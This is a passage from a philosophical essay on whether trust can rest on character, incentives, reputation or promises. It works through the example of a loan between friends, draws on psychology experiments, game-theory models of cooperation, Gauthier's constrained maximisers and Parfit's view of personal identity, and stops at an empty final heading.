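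A made-up example shows how both can be true. Anna's talkativeness averages 5 on a seven-point scale and Ben's averages 4, and at any given moment each of them is typically about 1.5 points above or below their own average. If you pick one moment from Anna's week and one from Ben's, Anna will be more talkative only about 68% of the time. But if each of them reports their talkativeness five times a day for a week and you compare their weekly averages, Anna's will be higher more than 99% of the time.

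This happens because the ups and downs largely cancel out. If the moments are independent of one another, averaging over k of them divides the typical deviation by the square root of k, so averaging 35 reports reduces it from 1.5 points to about 0.25. The lasting difference between Anna and Ben, which is one point, does not shrink. That difference accounts for only a tenth of the total variation in their talkativeness, well within the range that Alfano gives for traits, yet it determines which of them has the higher weekly average almost every time.

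So knowing someone's character helps more in predicting how they will act over many occasions than on a single one. If Daniel repays the 3,000 euros in ten instalments, his general punctuality should give Maria a fair idea of how many will arrive on time, though not which ones. If he has to repay it all on one day in April, his general punctuality is a weaker guide, and she would do better to ask what else will be happening in his life that month.

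Averages are also less reassuring for some traits than for others. Alfano takes Fleeson's work to suggest that most people's patterns of behaviour are predictable but amount at best to "low- or medium-fidelity" traits, which people display only some of the time. By the standards Doris suggested, that may be enough for compassion but not for loyalty. Few people would confide in a friend who keeps only nine secrets out of ten, even though his average is high.

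Stability over years can mean that people keep their places relative to one another, or that each person stays at the same level. A group of school-leavers could all become more punctual by the age of thirty and still rank in the same order as they did at eighteen. An employer choosing between them cares about the order, but a lender cares about the level, because she will lose her money if the borrower doesn't pay, however he compares with his friends.

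Moral character may also settle later than childhood impressions suggest. In one comparison, people who rated the moral traits of the same acquaintance agreed more closely about members of the general community than about students. Students' characters may still be forming, or their friends may have been reluctant to give harsh ratings, which would obscure real differences. Even after a person's average behavior settles, illness or injury can change it abruptly at any age, as seems to have happened with Gage.

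### Do judgments of character track anything real?

Even if people do have stable averages, others might be bad at judging them. The philosopher Christian Miller thinks most people have "mixed traits" rather than virtues or vices, and that these lead them to behave well in some conditions and badly in others. A person with a mixed trait for helping might readily help a stranger when slightly embarrassed but hold back when afraid of looking foolish. Church Life Journal's *Neither Virtuous nor Vicious*, which draws on Miller's work, describes a study in which 80% of people helped a stranger just after leaving a public bathroom, compared with 45% of people walking down a hallway. If Miller is right, most of our everyday judgments that someone is honest or cruel are false, because hardly anyone has such traits.

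Helzer and Critcher (2018), in *What Do We Evaluate When We Evaluate Moral Character?*, cite evidence that different observers tend to agree about a person's character and that their ratings tend to match the person's own. The agreement between observers would be hard to explain if descriptions such as "honest" and "cruel" fitted almost nobody.

Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since a false rumour can also make people agree. Miller could add that the ratings are only comparative. Friends may agree that Daniel is more honest than his brother even if neither is honest enough to be called honest. Miller does deny that a high score on a standard questionnaire for honesty and humility would be enough to make someone virtuous. This reply would save his theory but make it less alarming, because Maria needs to know how likely Daniel is to repay her, not whether he has the virtue of honesty. Comparative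 judgments can help her estimate that if she also knows how people like him usually behave.

The reply to Miller also points out that most of the evidence about mixed traits comes from encounters with strangers who drop papers or ask small favours. When people call someone compassionate, they may be thinking mainly of how he treats his friends, family and colleagues. A man who walks past a stranger's spilled papers but sits up all night with a sick friend would then be compassionate by the ordinary standard, though perhaps not by a philosopher's. The ordinary standard is parochial and gives strangers little reassurance, but it gives Maria more, because she is Daniel's friend and has seen how he treats friends.

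Helzer and Critcher think that judging character is mainly a way of deciding whether to invest in a relationship. They asked 186 students how morally relevant each of 40 positive traits was, and whether they would pursue a relationship with someone who lacked it. The two sets of ratings were very strongly correlated (0.87). In a separate study, people rated how well 60 traits described someone they liked. Honesty and fairness came near the top, cruelty and unfaithfulness near the bottom, and traits related to competence in between. These studies show what people care about when they judge character, but not how accurately they judge it.

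Helzer and Critcher also suggest that people expect a good character to respond to circumstances. They compare it to a car, which works properly if it responds as it should to the steering wheel and the brake. In an experiment they describe, participants judged a military commander deciding whether to order an airstrike that would kill several terrorist leaders and one innocent person. Some participants read that he could see a terrorist through the window of the building, and others that he could see the innocent person. Participants thought less of him if he ordered the strike with the innocent person in view. What he could see didn't change the strike's consequences, but participants assumed it would affect what weighed on his mind, and they wanted his decision to follow from that. If Helzer and Critcher are right, we expect good people's actions to change with the situation in ways that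 make sense, rather than to be the same everywhere.

### What people do with a record of character

Psychologists have also tested how beliefs about character affect what people risk, using a version of the trust game. In the ordinary game, a sender decides how much money to pass to a receiver, the experimenter multiplies that amount, and the receiver decides how much to give back. In this version, the receiver first had to solve a numerical puzzle. If the receiver succeeded, the money grew eightfold; otherwise it was lost. Senders saw how the receiver, in fact a computer program, had done on earlier puzzles, which indicated competence, and whether it had shared its profit in an earlier game, which the experimenters treated as a sign of character.

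In the first experiment, 328 students each had an imaginary 10 euros. They passed an average of 4.29 euros to a competent receiver who had shared before and 3.11 euros to an incompetent one who had shared. When the receiver had kept everything, they passed about 2 euros whether or not he was competent. The pattern was the same in two larger experiments, in which 648 and 1,000 people recruited online played for lottery tickets instead of euros. In the third experiment, senders who had passed any tickets could play again with the same receiver after seeing what he did. They passed about 6 of their 10 tickets to a competent receiver who had shared, but only about 2 to a competent one who had kept the profit.

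The researchers conclude that competence adds much to trust only when the other person's character seems good. This is plausible, since a skilled accountant who wants to cheat you is at least as bad as a clumsy one, but the rules of the game nearly guaranteed the result. Senders got nothing back unless the receiver both solved the puzzle and shared the profit, so they had no reason to care how clever a selfish receiver was. More surprisingly, the students sent more to a generous receiver with a record of failure than to a clever one with a record of selfishness, although the receivers' records suggested that neither would return anything. People seem to give some weight to good character even when they don't stand to gain from it.

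A fourth experiment, with 500 people, removed most of the risk of having a selfish partner by requiring receivers to return either a quarter or half of the profit. Senders then passed more tickets to competent receivers, whether generous or selfish, and in the first round the receiver's record of sharing made no significant difference.

In three of these four experiments, senders first had to judge the receiver's character from a single earlier decision. Whether that was sensible depends on how quickly people like the receiver change.

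### How long does one observation last?

A simple model gives a sense of how much stability prediction needs. Imagine a business partner who is either reliable or unreliable in any given period, and who switches from one to the other with probability s each time a new period begins. You know that he is reliable today. His chance of being reliable in the next period is 1 − s. After that it becomes harder to follow, because he may have switched and switched back, but the pattern is simple. Each period multiplies the gap between his chance of being reliable and one half by (1 − 2s). The gap starts at one half, so after n periods his chance of being reliable is

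1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2s)^n.

Suppose you gain 1 if you trust him and he honours it, and lose 2 if he betrays you. If p is the chance that he is reliable, your expected gain is p − 2(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than 2/3. Strictly, this is the threshold at which relying on him becomes worthwhile, since D'Cruz is right that predicting someone does not amount to trusting them. The table gives the results for five values of s.

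| Chance of switching each period (s) | Chance he is reliable after 1 period | Chance he is reliable after 10 periods | How long today's observation supports trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 91% | 54 periods |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 10 periods |
| 0.2 | 80% | 50% | 2 periods |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | Not at all |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | Every second period, indefinitely |

Your knowledge of a partner goes out of date more than five times as fast if his monthly chance of switching between reliable and unreliable is 5% rather than 1%, though he seems almost as steady. Daniel was abroad for 24 months. If he was reliable when he left and his monthly chance of switching was 1%, the chance that he is reliable now is about 81%. If his monthly chance of switching was 5%, it is about 54%.

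How much stability you need also depends on the stakes. If you lost 9 instead of 2 when your partner betrayed you, you would need to be more than 90% sure of him, and with s at 0.01 a single observation would justify trusting him for 11 periods instead of 54. Someone may be steady enough for you to lend him an umbrella but not nearly steady enough for you to lend him your savings.

The model also assumes that you know s, which in practice is often the hardest thing to find out. Suppose you have watched your partner for twenty periods and he has never switched. That would happen about 82% of the time if s were 0.01, and about 36% of the time if it were 0.05. So the record favours the lower value but doesn't rule out the higher one, and the difference between them matters a good deal for how long you can go without checking on him. Similarly, Daniel's earlier repayments give Maria evidence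 that he was reliable then, but much weaker evidence about how fast someone like him changes.

In the last row of the table, s is 1, so the partner switches every period. He is as unstable as anyone in the model could be, but if you know that he always switches and that he is reliable today, you can say exactly what he will be like a hundred periods from now. Someone with s at 0.95 is nearly as predictable as someone with s at 0.05, provided that you keep count of the periods. The partner with s at 0.5 is the hardest to predict. He changes half as often as the one who always switches, but knowing his behaviour today doesn't help you predict his behaviour tomorrow.

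To predict what someone will do, we need to know the pattern in how their behaviour changes, and staying the same is just the simplest pattern. A nurse who works nights every other week may miss every afternoon call one week and answer every one the next. Her friends know her rota, so they know when to call. A new acquaintance who reaches her once and assumes she is always free in the afternoon will be wrong every second week.

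## Can incentives, reputation or openness do the work of character?

Friends who know the nurse's rota can predict when she will answer the phone without knowing whether she is kind. Similarly, Maria could ask what Daniel would lose by keeping her money, who would hear about it, and how well he could hide his intentions. She might then be able to lend to him without judging his character.

### An interest in the relationship

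Russell Hardin thinks a good deal of trust works this way. He wrote in 2002 that I trust you because "you value the continuation of our relationship" and so have your own reasons to take my interests seriously (quoted in the list of terms of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records). He calls this "encapsulated interest", because my interests have become part of yours. Some incentives don't count, such as the salary deduction, which would make Daniel pay even if he never wanted to see Maria again. But if he repays her because he wants to keep her as a friend, or may need another loan, he has encapsulated her interest in getting the money back.

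This view suits people who know each other's interests but little else about their motives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out. But the same entry objects that the view counts the wrong people as trustworthy. An employer might treat the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them near him and daydream about them. He looks after enough of their interests to make them stay, but ignores their interest in not being objectified, since they won't leave over something they don't know about. Hardin could answer that we trust people in particular matters, and that this man is trustworthy about pay and holidays. If the women found out, they would probably say that he had been reliable but not trustworthy.

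The philosopher Lawrence Becker charged, more harshly, that trust of this calculating kind reduces to knowledge of other people and power over them. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* reports this charge and rejects it as an oversimplification. The charge seems unfair to Maria, who may know that Daniel values her friendship without being able to punish him.

*Trustworthiness and Moral Character* (Simpson, 2013) raises a more serious difficulty. It argues that many socially important forms of trustworthiness can't be explained solely by people pursuing their interests in response to outside rewards and sanctions, and that moral character is a plausible explanation of some of them. For example, a carer might be gentle when she washes a man with advanced dementia in his home, even though he won't remember it, nobody is watching, and he won't be her client for long. The value of a continuing relationship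 with him doesn't explain her gentleness. A defender of Hardin could reply that she has an interest in satisfying the agency that employs her and the daughter who visits on Sundays. That explains why she is careful not to bruise him, but it doesn't explain as well why she warms the water.

It is often hard to tell which explanation is right, because both motives are present. Hardin (2004) himself observes that in a very small, close society, moral commitment to the group and fear of sanctions encourage the same behaviour. A village shopkeeper who has never cheated anyone may be honest, or he may know that everyone would hear by evening if he did. His neighbours would learn more from how he behaves on holiday, where nobody knows him. Trifonov's partner learned Trifonov's motive only when his own posting ended.

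In his later book *Trust* (2023), Simpson adds that trust can be steadier than threats or manipulation. If Maria threatens to sue, Daniel has a reason to pay until he moves somewhere she can't reach him. If he accepts her trust and sees it as a reason to repay her, moving doesn't remove that reason. But Simpson thinks trust is itself unstable where betrayal is attractive and has few consequences, or where the trusted person has a weak character, and that a threat may then work better.

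### Trust and assurance

In *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and Midori Yamagishi use "assurance" for the perception that a partner's incentives will lead him to cooperate, and "trust" for a bias in how we judge a partner when we have incomplete information about him. Someone high in trust in this sense expects strangers to behave decently until she learns otherwise. This is not quite trust as philosophers describe it, since she might expect decency without being open to betrayal, but assurance is clearly a form of reliance.

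Yamagishi used the distinction to explain a puzzle about Japan. In *Cross-societal experimentation on trust*, he notes that people generally believe Japanese business relations depend on a high level of trust, yet observers such as Tocqueville and Fukuyama have described American society as having high general trust. Both views could be right if Japanese firms have assurance about their long-standing partners and Americans are readier to think well of strangers. A World Economic Forum article, *This is how trust changes across cultures* (2018), describes a comparison that fits this account, in which Japanese participants were more willing than British ones to make costly commitments to a relationship when doing so reduced their financial risk.

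In *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*, Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe tested the theory more directly with two experiments in those countries. They predicted that people would stick to particular partners more under social uncertainty, when a partner could gain by exploiting them and they can't tell whether he will. They also predicted that, under such uncertainty, people with high general trust would form these committed relations less often than people with low trust. The results supported both predictions. They leave open whether the more trusting participants were right about strangers, because the experiments examined who commits to a known partner.

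An interest in continuing a relationship can't fully explain how the relationship began, and people who rely on that interest alone may miss better deals. Suppose a restaurant owner has bought fish from the same wholesaler for twenty years, knowing that he can't afford to lose her business. A new wholesaler offers better fish for less, but he has no stake in keeping her business yet, so she lacks that assurance about him. If she insists on it, she will go on overpaying. Yamagishi and Yamagishi think that general trust helps people leave such relationships when staying becomes expensive.

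### How much future does cooperation need?

Game theorists have worked out how much people must care about the future for incentives to sustain a relationship. They usually start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 for you, 3 for your partner | 0 for you, 5 for your partner |
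| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for your partner | 1 for you, 1 for your partner |

If you play only once, you do better by defecting whatever your partner does. You get 5 instead of 3 if your partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if your partner defects. The same is true for your partner, so two self-interested players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose you play repeatedly, and both of you follow a strategy that ends cooperation after one defection. You cooperate until someone defects, and then you defect for ever. Let d be the discount factor, which is how much a payoff in the next round is worth to a player compared with the same payoff now. It falls below 1 if the player is impatient or if the game may end. A player who always cooperates gets

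3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

A player who defects today gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Two players can meet this condition without being honest or kind. They could dislike each other, or both have changed completely since last year, but the payoffs have to stay roughly the same. If the payoff for defecting rises from 5 to 9 in one round, a player needs a discount factor of at least (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 0.75, to keep cooperating. A partner with a discount factor of 0.6 will defect in that round, even if they have cooperated for years. Maria faces the same problem with Daniel's record of small loans.

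Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, neither can gain by cooperating. The argument also fails if both players know in advance which round will be the last. In round 20 of 20, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Then nothing they do in round 19 can affect round 20, so they defect in round 19 too, and so on back to the first round. Real people may not reason that far back, but a lender should still worry about a borrower who plans to leave for good.

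### When the partner may be replaced

Suppose a farmer sells vegetables to a supermarket chain and deals with one of its buyers. After each round there is a probability c that the chain moves this buyer to another job and brings in a successor. The successor starts afresh, so her payoffs don't depend on what the present buyer does today. The present buyer then has less to lose by cheating the farmer, because the punishment reaches her only if she is still there. Each future round counts for d(1 − c) where it used to count for d, and the condition becomes

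d(1 − c) ≥ 0.5.

With d at 0.9, cooperation survives as long as c is no more than about 0.44, so the buyer could face a two-in-five chance of moving after every round and still have reason to deal fairly. If d were only 0.6, cooperation would fail once c rose above about 0.17. The same condition applies to the farmer, because a new buyer who starts afresh won't punish him for having cheated her predecessor.

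The formula assumes that the buyer cares nothing for her successor. Suppose instead that she cares a little, and that the farmer would hold her conduct against whoever follows her. Take the extreme case in which the chain replaces its buyer after every round. If today's buyer cheats, she gains 2 and her successors lose 2 in each later round. With d at 0.9, those losses add up to 18. If she gives her successors' payoffs a weight of w relative to her own, she will cooperate when 18w is at least 2, so w need only be one ninth. Buyers who each stay for one round could therefore keep up cooperation indefinitely, provided that each cares this much about her successors and passes on the record.

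Both conditions matter. A buyer who thinks only of herself won't worry about what the farmer remembers, and even a buyer who cares about her successors has no reason to protect them from a farmer who forgets. Neither condition requires the buyers to have similar temperaments.

### Reputation needs a bearer

The farmer can also tell other farmers. Reputation gives people a reason to behave well even if they will never deal with the same partner again, because their next partner may know how they treated the last one. But this works only if the next partner can tell they are the same person.

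Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when people can abandon their names. They cite a woman who falsely told an online support group for eating disorders that she had one herself, along with an abusive boyfriend. When members discovered that she was lying, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another group. She was last heard from claiming to be dying of AIDS.

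In their model, a large population of players meets in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. After each round, a fraction *a* of them leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive. The history of every name is public. If nobody can change names, everyone can cooperate with newcomers and anyone in good standing, and defect for a round against anyone who has just misbehaved. This produces full cooperation if nobody makes mistakes and no more than half the players leave each round. The chance of staying, 1 − *a*, serves as the discount factor, and it must again be at least one half.

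That arrangement collapses if players can change names freely, because a player can cheat and then register again to receive the cooperation that others offer newcomers. In theory, the whole population could deter this by threatening to stop cooperating permanently after a single defection, but then one malicious player or one accidental defection would end cooperation for everyone. A sturdier solution is for established players to sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to accept this and cooperate anyway. Players then have a reason to keep a good name, since anyone who takes a new one has to go through the same treatment again.

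Friedman and Resnick found dues of this kind in practice. Among people who traded cards for the game *Magic* online, a trader without an established reputation had to mail his card first and hope the other would reciprocate. New sellers on the auction site eBay might have to accept lower prices. The dues fall on honest newcomers as well as on returning cheats, which is wasteful. In the model, the average payoff falls from 1 under full cooperation to 1 − a/(2 − a), where a is the share of players who leave each round. The payoff is about 0.95 if a tenth leave and about 0.89 if a fifth leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement does appreciably better.

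The model leaves out how suspicion feels, so the loss may be larger than it looks. In another case the paper cites, someone claiming to be a fifteen-year-old girl had deceived a support group for parents of premature babies for months. Many parents stopped posting, and the group began checking that members really had premature babies. Some newcomers found the atmosphere off-putting.

Charging for names would deter some cheats, but a fee high enough to deter the rich would keep out the poor. Friedman and Resnick prefer what they call "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers". An intermediary gives each person one pseudonym for a particular community and never issues a second, and it doesn't have to know which pseudonym belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to sealing a letter in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the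 outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, which names the pseudonym. Moore (2018) similarly argues that an identity can be durable without being a real name, as long as it stays the same within its setting, and that this is enough to support limited accountability.

Reputation works only if others can recognise its bearer from one occasion to the next, but the bearer's character can change in between. Reputation can still motivate someone who has changed. If Daniel's friends would all hear that he had cheated Maria, he has a reason to repay her even if he has become rather unscrupulous. His reputation is less useful as evidence of what he will do, because it describes him as he was before he went abroad.

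A name can also outlast the person behind it. Friedman and Resnick mention work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which people sell their names when they leave a market. A bakery owner who plans to retire at Christmas might be tempted to use cheaper flour in December, but he has a reason not to if he hopes to sell the bakery under its old name. His customers benefit until the sale, but afterwards they may trust a stranger because of the bread the previous owner sold for thirty years.

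### Feelings that others can detect

Reputation gives no protection when nobody can find out what a person did. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that feelings can protect people in such cases. Suppose two partners want to open a restaurant, and each could steal from the other without leaving a trace. A partner who would feel wretched about stealing still has a motive not to do it. If nobody could see this about her, her conscience would only cost her money. But if it shows in her face, voice and manner, and such signs are hard to fake, honest people will choose her as a partner. Her tendency to feel guilt then acts as a commitment device, something that binds her to a course of action in a way others can count on.

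The theory requires that people can recognise who will cooperate. Frank tested this with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, describe the experiment and their three attempts to repeat it. Frank and his colleagues put 99 students who didn't know one another into groups of three and let them talk for half an hour. The students knew that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two for up to three dollars, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem friendly. Their choices stayed secret. Each student also predicted what the other two would do, and these predictions were better than chance.

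Most of the later studies agree. Sparks and colleagues found no sign of accurate prediction in their first study, a small but clear effect in their second and a large one in their third. They then combined these with the original experiment and two other replications. Across all six, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times as high when the partner went on to cooperate as when the partner went on to defect, with a wide plausible range of 1.3 to 3.6. At 2.2, if players expected cooperation from 60% of the people who went on to defect, they would expect it from about 77% of those who went on to cooperate. That is a real difference, but someone choosing a business partner this way would often be wrong.

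The studies also can't show that players were detecting character, since players only had to predict one decision, which the other person would make almost at once. Someone might show in conversation that he means to cooperate today even if he usually doesn't, and half an hour of friendly talk may itself make people more cooperative. Prediction seems less accurate when people don't know beforehand that a game will follow, or when they only see pictures or videos of one another. It's also unclear whether knowing someone helps. In one of the earlier studies, the few players who already knew each other made no mistakes, but in the first study by Sparks and colleagues such players were right 70% of the time, which was no better than chance.

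The other problem is deception, because if an honest manner attracts partners, cheats gain by imitating it. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible evolutionary arms race between the ability to read others' intentions and the ability to mislead them. The race could end in a standoff, or one ability could gain an advantage. Frank answered that people scrutinise others more closely when they would lose more by meeting a cheat. If so, cheats should do best where almost everyone is honest and people have therefore stopped checking.

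### Dispositions that others can partly read

David Gauthier tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that even people who care nothing for one another have reason to become cooperative. He compared two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever will benefit him most, given what others are doing. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them, and defects against everyone else. She would repay a loan even if she had nothing to lose by keeping the money, which a straightforward maximiser would not do.

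Constrained maximisers would do better than straightforward maximisers if people could read one another perfectly, as programs might if they could inspect each other's code, because constrained maximisers would cooperate with each other and never with a cheat. If people were completely opaque, straightforward maximisers would do better. Gauthier thought people are "translucent", meaning that others can tell what kind of agent they are more often than chance but not always.

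His argument then depends on three numbers. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser takes a straightforward one for one of her own kind while he sees what she is, so that he exploits her. In all other meetings, both players defect and get 1. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two kinds of agent can expect:

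- constrained maximiser: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
- straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4rq

The constrained maximiser gains 2 whenever she finds a partner of her own kind and loses 1 whenever a cheat takes her in. The straightforward maximiser gains 4 from each victim. It therefore pays to be constrained if

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones only when p is more than 2.5 times q. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.2, constrained maximisers get 1.5 on average and straightforward ones get 1.4. If q rises to 0.3, the figures are 1.45 and 1.6, so cheating gives the higher average. The same is true when constrained maximisers are rare. If they make up a tenth of the population, and p and q have their original values, they get 0.94 and straightforward maximisers get 1.08.

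The laboratory results suggest that half an hour's acquaintance is not enough for Gauthier's argument to work. If two players' readings of each other are independent, the ratio of p to q can't exceed the odds ratio, which was about 2.2 in the combined studies. Gauthier's agents would need a ratio of 2.5 in an evenly divided population. The comparison is rough because the people in those studies weren't pure types, and the upper end of the plausible range for the odds ratio would be high enough. Old friends may also read each other better than strangers do. But the argument works only if people are fairly good judges of one another.

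Franssen (1994) raises a different objection in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. He first improves the model to allow for accidental exploitation, which occurs when one constrained maximiser recognises another but the other fails to recognise her. He then argues that the reasoning still works only for a single newcomer joining a population of people who follow fixed rules. If everyone is choosing what kind of agent to be, as rational people supposedly would, none of them can take r, the proportion of constrained maximisers, as given. Each would have reason to be constrained if, and only if, enough others were.

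### Is it rational to act on a useful disposition?

Even if people do better by being disposed to constraint, a disposition may be worth having without being rational to act on. Suppose a shopkeeper has such a terrible temper that he chases every thief, whatever the danger. Because people know this, hardly anyone steals from him. Then a visitor who has never heard of him steals a loaf of bread, and the shopkeeper follows him across an icy roof. His temper has saved him a lot of money by deterring thieves, but it is hard to believe that he has good reason to continue this chase.

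Critics say the same of the constrained maximiser. She had good reason to become someone who repays loans, because otherwise nobody would have lent to her. But now she has the money, the lender can't do anything if she doesn't repay, and she cares only about her own good. Her reasons for acquiring the disposition no longer apply, so she would do better to keep the money.

Gauthier replied that we should judge choices by the dispositions they express. He thought that if it is rational to be disposed to keep fair agreements with others who keep them, then it is rational to keep them when the time comes, even to your disadvantage. He saw no point in calling an agent's choices rational if they shut her out of agreements she would profit from. This reply seems too broad, because it would also make it rational for the shopkeeper to go onto the roof. In later work Gauthier therefore narrowed it.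 Roughly, it is rational to go through with a plan if you will still do better than if you had never adopted it. A borrower who repays a useful loan passes this test, since she is better off than if nobody had lent to her. Someone who carries out a threat that has already failed usually doesn't, since he would have done better never to make it.

The narrower view separates keeping promises from carrying out pointless threats, but a critic can still say that the borrower should compare repaying with keeping the money, because those are the only options she has left. If her only aim is her own good, it isn't obvious why she should now consider what would have happened without the loan.

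Maria can lend without settling this dispute, because she needs to know whether Daniel will repay her, not whether an ideal egoist would. But if his willingness to repay lasts only until he thinks it over with the money in his account, reading his face correctly today won't help her. Frank's and Gauthier's agents need a disposition that lasts from when others read it until it requires a sacrifice. Suppose the money is due in spring, six months away, and Maria can see beyond doubt that Daniel is reliable now. With the earlier model's 5% monthly chance of switching, the chance that he will be reliable when the money is due is only about 77%.

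## Does a promise still bind after one of the parties has changed?

Maria can estimate how likely Daniel is to repay a new loan without deciding whether he still owes her the 500 euros he borrowed before he went abroad. Even a debtor who is certain to default still owes the money. But Daniel might say that the patient, shy man who borrowed it no longer exists, and that he, a different man, shouldn't have to pay the debt. Derek Parfit gave reasons to think this might be a good excuse after a big enough change, though most people would call it a poor one.

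### Identity as a matter of degree

Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) contrasts two views of what makes someone the same person over time. On the Simple View, identity is a further fact beyond all the facts about body and mind. It holds completely or not at all, so any future person must be either me or someone else, whatever happens in between. On the Complex View, which Parfit prefers, identity consists only in continuities of body and mind, much as a nation's survival consists in continuities of its people and political system. We may be unsure whether the same English nation survived the Norman Conquest, but once we know how far its people and institutions continued, there is nothing more to find out.

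The mental continuities are made up of direct links, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a character trait. Psychological connectedness is the number and strength of such links between two times, so it comes in degrees. Continuity requires only a chain of them. Daniel may remember nothing of a certain day ten years ago, but he has continuity of memory with it if on every day since he remembered the day before. Connectedness usually weakens with time, but Parfit remarks that an old man can be closer to himself as a child than to himself as a youth.

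To make the Complex View plausible, Parfit imagines a range of cases in which more and more of someone's cells are replaced by less and less accurate copies. The person clearly survives at one end of the range and clearly doesn't at the other. Parfit finds it unbelievable that identity would vanish at one precise point in between. A defender of the Simple View could insist that an undetectable point exists, but it is hard to see why replacing one more cell should matter so much.

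To reach a conclusion about promises, Parfit adds the moral assumption that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it is more plausible to claim that it matters less, and in extreme cases not at all. Most of us already think this way about families, since we feel a stronger duty to help a sister than a distant cousin. If the same is true of connectedness, a person who is only weakly connected to the one who made a promise may be less bound by it, or not bound at all.

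Parfit's argument would do little to release Daniel from his promise. Daniel was away for only two years, and he remembers the loan, the friend who made it and promising to repay it. The argument applies better to a promise made forty years ago, or to a man like Gage after his accident.

### The Russian's wife

Parfit thinks it matters which party to a promise changes. Someone who worries that the recipient will change can say, "I shall help you, and all your later selves." I can promise you that I'll help a third person, so I can surely promise to help your later selves. But if I say that I and all my later selves will help you, you may reply that I can speak only for my present self, just as I can't make promises for my brother.

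A change in the recipient can even make a promise harder to escape. Normally the recipient can release the person who made the promise. But if the promise was made to the recipient's earlier self, nobody may be left to do this, as when someone promises a dying man to look after his children and he then dies.

Parfit imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He also asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists and that her husband is only his later self. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.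 Parfit thinks she might well feel that she owes it to the young man she married to refuse, and that her husband can't release her from her promise.

Some promises to ignore a person's later pleas can be explained without later selves. If you ask me never to give you cigarettes, however much you plead, I may ignore your pleading because addiction clouds your judgment. But the Russian in Parfit's example has come to want different things while his judgment remains sound. Parfit holds that a person of sound mind can normally release others from what they promised him, so if the wife is still bound, it must be because the man now asking is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to.

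The phrase "later self" can make a gap in this reasoning hard to see. Parfit notes that it may merely report that the links between two stages of a life are weak, or it may also imply that this weakness matters morally. Everyone can agree that the husband is a later self in the first sense, but that doesn't settle whether he can release his wife from her promise.

Parfit thought that the Complex View makes it more plausible that later selves are less bound by earlier promises, but does not entail it. Someone who believes that we inherit our parents' commitments could also believe that later selves inherit the commitments of earlier ones. Parfit added that most of us don't think our promises bind our children.

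### Beck's reply

The example relies on the principles that only the recipient of a promise can release the person who made it and that nobody can bind someone else by promising. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts both for the sake of argument and claims that the young Russian violates the second. He gives away land that, on Parfit's way of speaking, another self will inherit. If he can't bind his later self, he has no right to do this, and if he can, the later self starts out with existing obligations.

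Parfit could answer that a legal document, not a promise, gives the land away, and that the law often lets one person decide what another will receive. A grandfather can leave his house to a charity and disappoint his heirs. But the young Russian, unlike the grandfather, doesn't yet own what he is giving away. If his later self is like another person, the wife has promised to help one man give away another man's inheritance, and she would have good reason to doubt that such a promise binds her.

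Beck also points out that the wife will have changed. He supposes that about twenty years pass between her promise and her husband's request, and recalls Parfit's admission that he remembered very little of his own experiences from twenty years earlier. If the wife has changed as much as her husband, her promise no longer binds her. If both have changed only partly, she is still somewhat bound, but he still has some power to release her, because he has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories, projects and other traits, and she made her promise to the whole man. Beck says it is "anybody's guess" whether her remaining obligation and his remaining power cancel out.

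The marriage then comes into question, because it rests on vows. If the wife is a new self, she has made no vows and isn't the wife whose consent the document requires. Even if she hasn't changed, her vows lasted only until her husband's death, and Parfit compares the husband's change of self to a death, so she would be his widow. The couple could avoid this by also making their vows to each other's later selves, but no wording could bind the later selves of the person making the vow. Beck concludes that nobody who accepts Parfit's view can sincerely make a long-term promise.

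That conclusion is too strong. Parfit said only that his view makes it more plausible that a later self is less bound, and psychological connections weaken gradually, so a marriage wouldn't end on a particular day. A legal marriage also continues whether or not the spouses still resemble the people who entered it. But Beck is right that we can't apply the idea to the husband alone. Anyone who uses it to escape one promise must also apply it to all the others, including those that other people have made to him.

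### What promises are for

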